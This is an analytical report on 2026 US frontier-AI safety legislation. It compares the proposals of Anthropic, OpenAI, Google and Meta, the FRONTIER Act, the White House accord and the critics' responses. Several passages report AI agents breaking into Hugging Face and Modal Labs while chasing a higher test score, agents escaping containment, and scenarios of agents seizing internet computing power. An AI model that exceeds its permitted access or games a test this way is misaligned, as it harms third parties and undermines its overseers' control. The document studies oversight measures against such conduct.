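Anthropic (2026) would apply the rules to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly bring in an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report and the most capable models and then publish a review. Anthropic worried that companies would look for a lenient evaluator, so it suggested that agencies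 rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

Fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic gave no percentage, but even 1 percent of the $47 billion a year it was earning in May would be $470 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

Amodei wrote in the essay that a model's release should be "blocked or reversed" if it didn't meet high safety standards. Anthropic's framework, however, recommended the tests and fines outright but offered only a range of options for blocking, and said policymakers could begin with a lighter one. An agency might act if a developer hadn't published its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until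 the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

One optional safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If an evaluator decided that a model was safe but the agency's scientists thought it could help a terrorist make a virus, the agency could do nothing unless it showed that the evaluator was unsuitable or had too little time or access. This would protect companies from a vindictive official, but it would make public safety depend on the evaluators, and Anthropic admits that a mature evaluation industry doesn't exist yet. Amodei compared his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, but the framework didn't require the evaluator to finish before each release.

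Anthropic was much firmer about state laws. It wrote that Congress shouldn't preempt them without a federal law that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, it said, Congress should override state rules only on the specific subjects the federal law regulates, and complying with that law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits under state law. Trump was urging Congress to override state AI rules at the time, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Advocates could use Anthropic's standard to judge its position on any later federal bill, although its vagueness about blocking left room to argue over which of its measures was the strongest.

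### The break-ins and the employees' letter

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed incidents, and by late September Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating tens of thousands of incidents between them, according to Axios reporting cited in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Loss of control had been easy to dismiss as speculation when California debated SB 1047, but legislators could now point to real victims. The break-ins also changed what executives said. Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and Shah (2026), in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, linked OpenAI's September request to Congress to such incidents. But Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, still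 preferred voluntary commitments.

Some employees wanted to go further than new rules, and by the end of July OpenAI researchers had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said companies had to coordinate to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Gao, a current employee, said publicly that survival depended on slowing down, whereas two years earlier almost half the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter had hidden their names. Altman, his chief executive, partly agreed, saying on a podcast that the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to protect itself.

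Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent AI companies from coordinating a pause. Competitors generally can't agree to limit what they sell, and a joint delay could look like such an agreement even if its purpose was safety. Companies that all want to slow down may therefore still need the government's help. This differs from the usual argument for legislation, that companies will break their promises, because antitrust law might stop them from making a joint promise at all.

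### OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory rules

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation eight days before Anthropic released its framework. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI had described preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors that the rest of its plan depended on.

On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The requirements would include common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. Developers would also have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, such as breaking out of the limits people had set. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* listed compulsory alignment tests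 before deployment among them, but Lehane described such a test only as a step OpenAI had taken with its own Astra model.

Lehane endorsed four California bills the same day. The table follows his descriptions of them.

| Bill | Subject | Who bears the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Designating independent organisations to assess AI risks | The assessors |
| AB 1405 | Registration, independence and transparency of AI auditors | The auditors |
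| SB 1119 | Age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Chatbot companies |
| AB 1864 | Screening by companies that make synthetic genes or the equipment for it | Gene-synthesis companies |

Of the four bills, only SB 1119 puts its main duties on companies in OpenAI's business. The endorsements also mattered less because the Legislature had already passed all four. Lehane described the bills as headed to the governor, but The Next Web reported that Newsom had signed two of them the day before. Internazionale's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) identifies those two as SB 813 and AB 1405, which OpenAI's support came too late to affect.

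Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI hadn't previously endorsed some of these bills, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. The company's position on state laws in general had changed more. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety", and asked him to imagine trying to win the Space Race while California's aerospace firms struggled with state-by-state regulation. Thirteen months later, Lehane wanted states to "fill the vacuum and raise the bar" until Congress acted.

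He presented this partly as a continuation of OpenAI's earlier position, writing that the company "has supported" SB 53, although it had praised the law only after Newsom signed it.

Lehane also didn't name a federal bill, although the FRONTIER Act had been before the House since July. He wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", even if it wasn't exactly what the company would have designed. Campaigners can quote that statement back to OpenAI later, but it doesn't yet commit the company to a position on a specific bill.

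*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI wanted to make the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation the government's main testing body but didn't address whether the centre should be able to halt releases. In 2023 Altman had told the Senate that an AI agency should "clearly" be able to take away a company's licence.

### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

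Three days after Lehane's post, Amodei (2026) argued in another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies had to slow the rate at which they improved their models. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group might take over much of the internet's computing power and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

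His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so they could check its training methods and daily safety practices as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He said some of these measures would need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He didn't want a halt to training or technical progress.

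Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and called on governments to require it of other companies. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

Embedded evaluators would make it much harder to skip a safety test unnoticed, and could reassure each company that its rivals weren't neglecting safety. But the commitment was voluntary, and Anthropic could remove the evaluators. Amodei replied, in comments quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that passing laws "can take time", so companies should set standards together while legislators worked. This is reasonable if the companies keep pushing for the law, but otherwise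 the temporary arrangement may become permanent.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI, with the leaders of six companies. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list them as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Musk. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company should:

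1. monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the internal and external reports and make sure problems are fixed.

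The third step went further than the White House commitments of 2023, which included some outside testing but no audits. It also weakened any later argument that audits were unworkable, since even Musk and Zuckerberg had agreed to them. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The auditor reports to the company's own board committee, and none of the four steps requires anyone to tell the government or the public. A company could therefore learn that its controls had failed and keep the finding secret without breaking the accord.

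Asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding." In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks objected that the signatories wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four steps, words a government lawyer would strike from a security agreement. But the accord does contain a promise, because it says near the end that the companies "are committed to doing this". The official's other objection, that nothing in the accord changes the companies' commercial reasons to keep going, is harder to answer.

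Safety advocates responded to Trump that a morally binding agreement isn't enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Some campaigners were already asking for much more. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered both the accord and the launch of Team Human, a public movement that wants an international agreement to slow AI down.

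Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text says it may eventually make sense to put the four steps into law. But a pledge can make a law seem less necessary, and Johnson, who preferred voluntary commitments, was at the meeting. The accord was far from what Amodei had requested in June, when he wanted evaluators to publish their findings and the government to be able to block a model. He told reporters that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion".

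### What Anthropic and OpenAI told California

Newsom had meanwhile asked for ideas that California could turn into law. His order of 18 September, N-9-26, told state agencies to recommend further safeguards for the most powerful AI systems and set a 16 November deadline for proposals. Anthropic replied on 15 October and OpenAI on 20 October. The table is based on *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, a Russian-language comparison of their submissions.

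| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Independent evaluators assess developers' safety claims and publish the results | Technical assessments of safety evidence, separate from audits of compliance |
| Frequency | Developers' risk reports at least every six months | Audits every year; technical assessments when serious risks arise |
| Models used inside the company | Risk reports cover them if they are much more capable than public models | Technical assessments cover training, testing and internal use |
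| Help for evaluators | A common fund managed by the state pays them | California and a federal standards agency write common standards |
| Stopping a dangerous model | The Attorney General can ask a court to suspend its release, internal use or further development | Developers must build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them |

OpenAI's distinction between assessments and audits is useful because an auditor can confirm that a company ran every test its framework promised, even if the tests were useless. A technical assessor would check whether the tests and safeguards worked. Anthropic's payment scheme addresses the separate problem that an evaluator who depends on a developer for fees has a reason to be lenient.

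Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans for stopping a model would work in different emergencies. If an agent escapes on a Friday night, a company that can cut off its network access within minutes will help far more than a court hearing on Monday. But somebody else needs the power to stop a model if the company insists it is safe. Anthropic's plan covers both cases, because it also includes "circuit breakers" that can isolate a single agent or customer, or shut down a whole model. OpenAI would make shutdown a legal duty, but the developer would still decide in the moment whether the danger was serious enough.

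Both companies had changed their positions considerably since SB 1047. OpenAI had opposed that bill, which included a shutdown requirement, and Anthropic had objected to letting the Attorney General seek court orders before any harm occurred. Anthropic now proposed such a power, to be used only after an independent review had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. It also went further than in June, when its options for blocking covered the release of models but not their internal use or development.

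### Google and Meta

Google and Meta asked for less government control. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Google wants a Federal AI Regulation Organization, which the industry would fund and the government would supervise. Developers would submit their own certification to it before releasing any "significantly more capable" model. Established audit firms would review companies every year, at first mainly to check whether they had followed their own procedures. Google's plan is therefore closer to Illinois' new audit law than to Anthropic's proposal, and it gives officials no general power to block a release.

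Zuckerberg rejects reviews before release, arguing that delaying a model "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. He wants companies to share partly trained models and technical staff with the government during training instead. He has a point about timing, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, so a check just before release would have come too late. But access during training would offer little protection if officials had no power to act when they saw a dangerous model. His plan also doesn't mention outside audits, though he signed an accord that calls for them.

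### The regulatory capture objection

Some critics worry that companies like Anthropic are too keen on regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that he said were damaging startups. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fear of AI. Clark told Bloomberg he found the attack perplexing. Amodei answered a week later that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million.

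The suspicion continued when OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53. Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that the company wanted a regulatory moat, meaning rules that keep competitors out. Pielemeier and colleagues also cite competitors' objections to the big companies' proposals, including a post by Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, about who gets to define the rules for AI.

There are good reasons to be suspicious when large AI companies support binding safety laws. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for large and small companies. If lawyers, tests and reports cost $20 million a year, that is about 0.04 percent of the revenue Anthropic reported in May but 20 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million. Companies that help to write a law can also steer it towards dangers they already test for and evaluators they already know. A duty to shut models down is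 hardest on the developers of open models, which are some of the cheapest alternatives to Claude and ChatGPT.

The rules these companies proposed wouldn't do most of this, because the duties would fall mainly on the companies that proposed them. Under Anthropic's framework, a company with $100 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would have no duties, whatever it trained. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for fewer hurdles for smaller companies that aren't working at the frontier. Lehane wanted the federal rules to apply only to a "handful" of well-funded laboratories and warned against turning them into a policy on open models. In its October letter, OpenAI said that a developer can't always switch off copies of an open model on other people's computers, and that each company's duties should match what it actually controls.

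The objection is stronger for a new rival with rich investors. A laboratory that spent over $1 billion a year on research would come under Anthropic's framework even if it had no customers, provided its models passed the computing threshold. The $20 million would take up to 2 percent of that budget, and such a company might catch up with Anthropic. But there is a sound safety reason to include it, because it could build a model capable of causing a catastrophe before it sold anything.

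More evidence supports another kind of capture, in which companies keep the rules close to what they already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign AI rules through June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. For example, California and New York both dropped independent audits from their bills after industry lobbying. This history is a reason for stricter rules that the companies don't write, whereas Sacks' complaint points towards fewer rules. Anthropic's October proposal fits neither kind of capture well, since it would let a court halt the company's own models. However, such an offer commits the company to little until it appears in a bill.

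## Anthropic's draft federal bill and the demand for a stronger one, October to December 2026

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shown to a few congressional offices. Its wording seemed to deny states the power to ask a court to suspend a dangerous model, a power Anthropic had suggested giving California the day before. Most safety advocates who commented on the draft thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

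### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the full draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors broke it up and introduced the safety rules separately on 23 July.

The bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same computing threshold as SB 53, 10²⁶ operations, and adds two tests of size. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Developers must pass both tests, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion on research but sold nothing would fit neither category.

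Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, as in California, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they were following it. They would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Losing control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 didn't clearly cover. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million.

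The biggest change from SB 53 is that companies would no longer have the final say over what their frameworks contain. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year. Companies could still rewrite their frameworks, but they would have to meet those requirements. The bill lets officials raise its computing and spending thresholds but not lower them, so the law wouldn't cover a dangerous model that needed less computing power.

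Very large developers would also need a federally licensed evaluator to judge whether their safeguards were good enough, including for models they used only internally. The test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgement, since nobody can measure the benefits or the risk well. The evaluator would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, so the company couldn't hide a bad result. The company would then have 14 days to describe what it would fix, and the evaluator would have another seven to decide whether that was enough.

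If the evaluator decided a company hadn't done enough and the company refused to do more, the bill's own penalties would not cover that refusal, although the under secretary's rules could make some fixes compulsory. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed evaluators, praised the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

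If a catastrophe were imminent, the commerce secretary could order a company to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary would have to give reasons, but the order would take effect as soon as the company received it.

### How Anthropic's draft compares

Anthropic's draft would also require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

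The table compares the two bills. Its column on Anthropic's draft mostly follows Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

| Subject | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator licensing | Federal licence, which the government can revoke | Registration only; evaluators certify themselves |
| Rulemaking | Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks and assessments | Almost none |
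| Model blocking | Commerce secretary issues an order | Commerce must persuade a federal judge |
| Security | Company explains how it protects unreleased weights, subject to federal minimums | Stronger provisions on security programmes |
| Automated AI research | Not a separate category of catastrophic risk | Specific provisions |
| Preemption | State duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | The same subjects, and apparently state orders to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

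FRONTIER would let states keep their consumer protection powers, according to a summary by BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. State attorneys general could also sue companies that broke the federal law.

Much of the early press coverage was about how much harm a model would have to threaten before the government could block it, which the bill set at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government would be powerless against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. This is a reasonable complaint about blocking, but it applies equally to the FRONTIER Act, which has the same thresholds.

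FRONTIER's broader list of dangers is a better reason to prefer it. Under Anthropic's draft, the harm must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. FRONTIER also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a model that does something like murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight.

### Blocking a model, step by step

Suppose an evaluator finishes testing a model at noon on a Monday and concludes that an amateur could soon use it to make a virus that would kill hundreds of people. Under Anthropic's draft, this would follow:

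1. The evaluator has until noon on Thursday to tell the Commerce Department about the "imminent enumerated risk".
2. Commerce decides whether the danger meets the threshold. A virus that could kill hundreds does, provided the risk is foreseeable and imminent.
3. Commerce prepares its own case, separate from the evaluator's, and explains in detail why nothing less than blocking the model would prevent the catastrophe.
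4. It takes this case to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and considers the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.
5. If the judge agrees, the court suspends the model.

CNA reported that the draft barred every other federal agency and official from suspending the model, so only the developer could stop it until the judge ruled.

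FRONTIER also gives the evaluator up to 72 hours to report, but the commerce secretary could then act without going to court. Even that could be too slow. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, so if an evaluator took the full three days to report a similar attack, the attack would already be over.

A judge would also have to decide how likely a catastrophe must be. Suppose experts put the chance that an attacker will use a model to kill 10,000 people at 1 percent. The expected death toll is 100, twice the threshold, but by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. One judge might call this a foreseeable, imminent risk, and another might not. If the order would certainly cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars, the instruction to consider the developer's losses could lead more judges to decide that the risk doesn't qualify.

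Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that the draft told judges to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it. He may have overstated the effect, because Commerce would already have had to prove an imminent catastrophe, and few judges would overlook that. But a judge who doubted the evidence would have an explicit reason in the statute to refuse to block the model.

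### The critics' case

Calvin said he felt "viscerally angry" at several points while reading the draft. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduced, he argued that the draft would leave people less protected against catastrophe than they already were. State courts can order companies to stop dangerous conduct. The draft would apparently have ended that power for catastrophic risks from AI models and given the federal government a replacement that was hard to use.

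The reason this mattered became clear a month later, when California sued OpenAI and asked a state court to change how the company works. Anthropic's draft would have preserved state liability law, so victims could still have sued for damages. But if Calvin read the draft correctly, a state judge could no longer have suspended a model to prevent a catastrophe.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI was particularly surprised that evaluators wouldn't need a licence. If one evaluator charges $10 million for a six-month examination, another charges $1 million for a two-week one, and both satisfy the law, a company that only wants to comply will hire the second. Bullock granted that Anthropic might trust itself to choose well, but asked whether it trusted OpenAI to do the same. Anthropic had proposed safeguards against lenient evaluators in June, but under its bill Commerce couldn't set any standards for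 evaluators.

Shakeel Hashim of Transformer thought the lack of rulemaking was indefensible for a company that expected AI to advance so quickly. If Commerce can't update the rules and the states can't add their own, only Congress can respond to a new danger. Nat Purser of AVERI told him that a law that replaces state safety rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

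Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, argued that by Anthropic's own standard, the draft shouldn't have preempted any state laws. He quoted Anthropic's June condition that Congress should preempt state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's framework. He said the draft was weaker than the framework and in places weaker than existing state laws, such as on internal use and reporting deadlines.

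Bores was clearly right that the draft was weaker than the June framework on evaluators, since it dropped the safeguards against lenient ones. It is harder to say whether the draft's blocking power was also weaker, because the framework had been vague about blocking. Bores also complained that the bill "closely matches" the framework, which doesn't fit easily with his claim that it was weaker. His underlying objection was that even the full framework was out of date after the summer's break-ins.

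Zvi Mowshowitz was most worried about the timing. He had warned that companies might use the last weeks of a Republican Congress to pass preemption in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement, and he thought Anthropic was now circulating that kind of bill. He admitted he hadn't yet read the text, so his first post relied on people who had.

### Anthropic's defence

Over the weekend after the leak, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that congressional staff had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill. The draft left out some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay, that were so new the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law.

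He defended preemption as politically necessary, writing that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere, so a bill has to address their concerns. He also thought a single national standard made sense for public disclosure and incident reporting. But *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he conceded the wording was "not precise enough". Anthropic would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. That would meet part of Calvin's objection, although requiring a company to have a shutdown switch is different from ordering it to use one.

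Cimino said that Anthropic had taken its threshold figures from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He said a court deciding whether to block a model should act quickly in an emergency but apply a meaningful standard, because officials could abuse the power to halt a model. He compared this to how courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces and from chemicals.

Mowshowitz rejected the comparison. He pointed out that under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He also thought a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, so officials should be able to stop the model before arguing about it.

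Anthropic had reason to fear the government. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February, and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Three weeks of revenue at the rate Anthropic reported in May is about $2.7 billion, although the suspension covered only some of its models. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded, unhappily, that Anthropic worried more about the president being able to stop it at will than about the dangers it had itself described.

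Bullock thought this fear might justify some of the bill's weaknesses. His first reaction was that Anthropic deserved credit for "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill", which was more than other frontier developers had offered. He wrote that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER on rulemaking and emergency shutdown, but those are also the powers that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse, so even somebody who took safety seriously might want to limit them.

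He also thought the draft improved on FRONTIER in some ways. It specified that companies would employ auditors continuously, and it gave auditors better access to information, though he thought the access provision still had constitutional problems. Hashim likewise praised its rules on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

The danger of abuse is a good argument for involving a judge, but not for letting evaluators work without a licence or for barring state courts from suspending a model. The judge also wouldn't have to rule before a model is stopped. Congress could let Commerce stop a model immediately but make the order expire within a few days unless a court confirmed it. A hostile president could then do some damage to a company, but only for those few days.

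It is also unclear how much the draft would have protected Anthropic. Cimino said it would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place. If that was right, the administration could have used export controls against the company again, as it had in June. But press reports described an explicit ban on any other agency suspending a model.

### The five principles of 30 November

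Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published the second part of his essay on pacing the frontier. It proposed five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table compares the principles with the October draft and with what Anthropic says it already does. It draws on Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

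| Amodei's proposal | Anthropic's own practice | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release | Has begun to do this | Reports on new models |
| Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block release, training or internal use over an unacceptable risk | Tests models before release | Evaluators without a licence; a judge can block over an imminent catastrophe |
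| Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | Evaluators already work inside the company | Auditors on a continuing basis |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successors | Trial of a 14-day wait | Provisions on automated research, but apparently no wait |
| Power to block training or deployment if safeguards don't keep up with capabilities | Has delayed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks | Blocking only over an imminent catastrophe |

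Amodei's proposals would let the government act much earlier than the draft, which made officials wait until a catastrophe was imminent. Under the fifth principle, they could stop a company from training a very capable model because its security was poor, even if nobody was about to misuse the model. Amodei left the specific thresholds to a qualified agency.

He also moved towards the critics on state laws. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further "in most areas". A company that complied with the federal rules could still be sued for failing to take reasonable care. But "most areas" leaves room for some preemption, and Cimino had defended a single national standard for disclosure and incident reporting, which are among the main subjects of existing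 state laws. Advocates won't know which areas the phrase excludes until Anthropic supports or opposes a particular clause.

Anthropic's measures are more extensive than the table shows. It moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January to protect the weights better and improve alignment, and said it would wait longer if the work wasn't finished. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others. It says it found and corrected more than 18,000 internal security problems. According to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, the company has also delayed using one advanced model internally.

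Amodei described these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so they are weaker than an ordinary voluntary pledge. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. But it points out that the prospectus for the company's stock market listing had disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement there carries legal risk. Investors therefore had more legal protection against a false claim about the delay than the essay's readers did.

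The embedded evaluators are a better test, because Anthropic promised them in September and outsiders can describe what they were allowed to see. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic hasn't fully kept the promise. In his view, both Anthropic and OpenAI have done some good by letting evaluators in, but neither has given them access to everything an employee could see, because that would expose trade secrets and take a lot of effort. If a company only partly carries out its own idea, a law would need to define the access in detail.

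### A speed limit on self-improvement

The waiting period was the newest of the five proposals. Amodei accepts AI that helps people build models, but he wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that he compared the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control. The wait would also give people time to test a model before it shaped the next one. Companies could still use the model for safety work in the meantime, and an agency could extend the wait.

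Suppose each generation of models helps to build the next, and a company must wait before it can start. The table shows how many generations it could build in a year, using made-up research times.

| Research time per generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73.0 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

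If each generation takes 90 days of research, Anthropic's 14-day trial changes little. If AI cut the research to five days, a company with no wait could produce 73 generations in a year, while one with a 90-day wait could produce at most about four. The rule therefore slows companies most when progress is fastest, which is when people would have the least time to notice a problem.

The proposed wait doesn't limit how much better each generation is, and a company could keep working with its older models in the meantime. The proposal would also have to specify which research counts as safety work, which is often hard to separate from other research. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, said the industry could still get "dangerously close to the line" and that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

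### Bullock's challenge and the case for a ban

In a post that Common Dreams (2026) reproduced, Bullock called the essay "very good" but no longer gave Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. He didn't believe the October draft had been a mistake, and predicted that Anthropic would go on opposing strong federal and state safety bills whatever its employees said. Amodei had written that he would make advocating for his five principles "one of my top priorities". Bullock said that if Anthropic did put significant resources behind such a bill, he would start to see it as "basically a good actor again".

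His challenge to write the bill and ask Anthropic for a public position is fair, and the company would lose nothing by it if Amodei meant what he wrote. Some of his other claims went too far. He said the October draft hadn't tried to do any of the sensible things in the essay, but it included outside evaluators, continuing audits and a blocking power, some of which he had praised himself. He also said that everything about Anthropic's past lobbying fitted a company that wanted as little democratic oversight as possible. That complaint is much stronger about Congress than about the states, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 early, supported Illinois' audit law and opposed the bill that would have shielded it from lawsuits.

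Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which studies how advanced AI might develop, rejected the approach itself. They argued that regulators can't judge models case by case because scientists can't reliably predict what a model might do. They said a regulator would approve dangerous models by mistake, and companies could carry on "with a stamp of approval".

Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests support part of this. Putting the burden of proof on companies wouldn't solve the problem either. If Westover and Sheffield are right, no company could prove that the most capable models were safe, and the rule would amount to a ban on those models.

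The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulation. The pause would temporarily avoid the measurement problem, since nobody would need to work out which advanced models were safe. The permanent ban would bring it back, because somebody would have to decide when a model had become superintelligent, and its developer would have a strong incentive to argue that it hadn't.

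Amodei objects to a pause mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to slow China down instead, by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment and cutting off remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Mowshowitz asked him whether he would favour a pause that included every country. A yes would mean that he and Sanders disagree mainly about whether other countries would join, while a no would mean that China isn't his real reason for opposing a pause.

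### The calendar in Congress

Legislators also had narrower bills than FRONTIER to choose from. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill in July to create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, with voluntary incident reports. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down.

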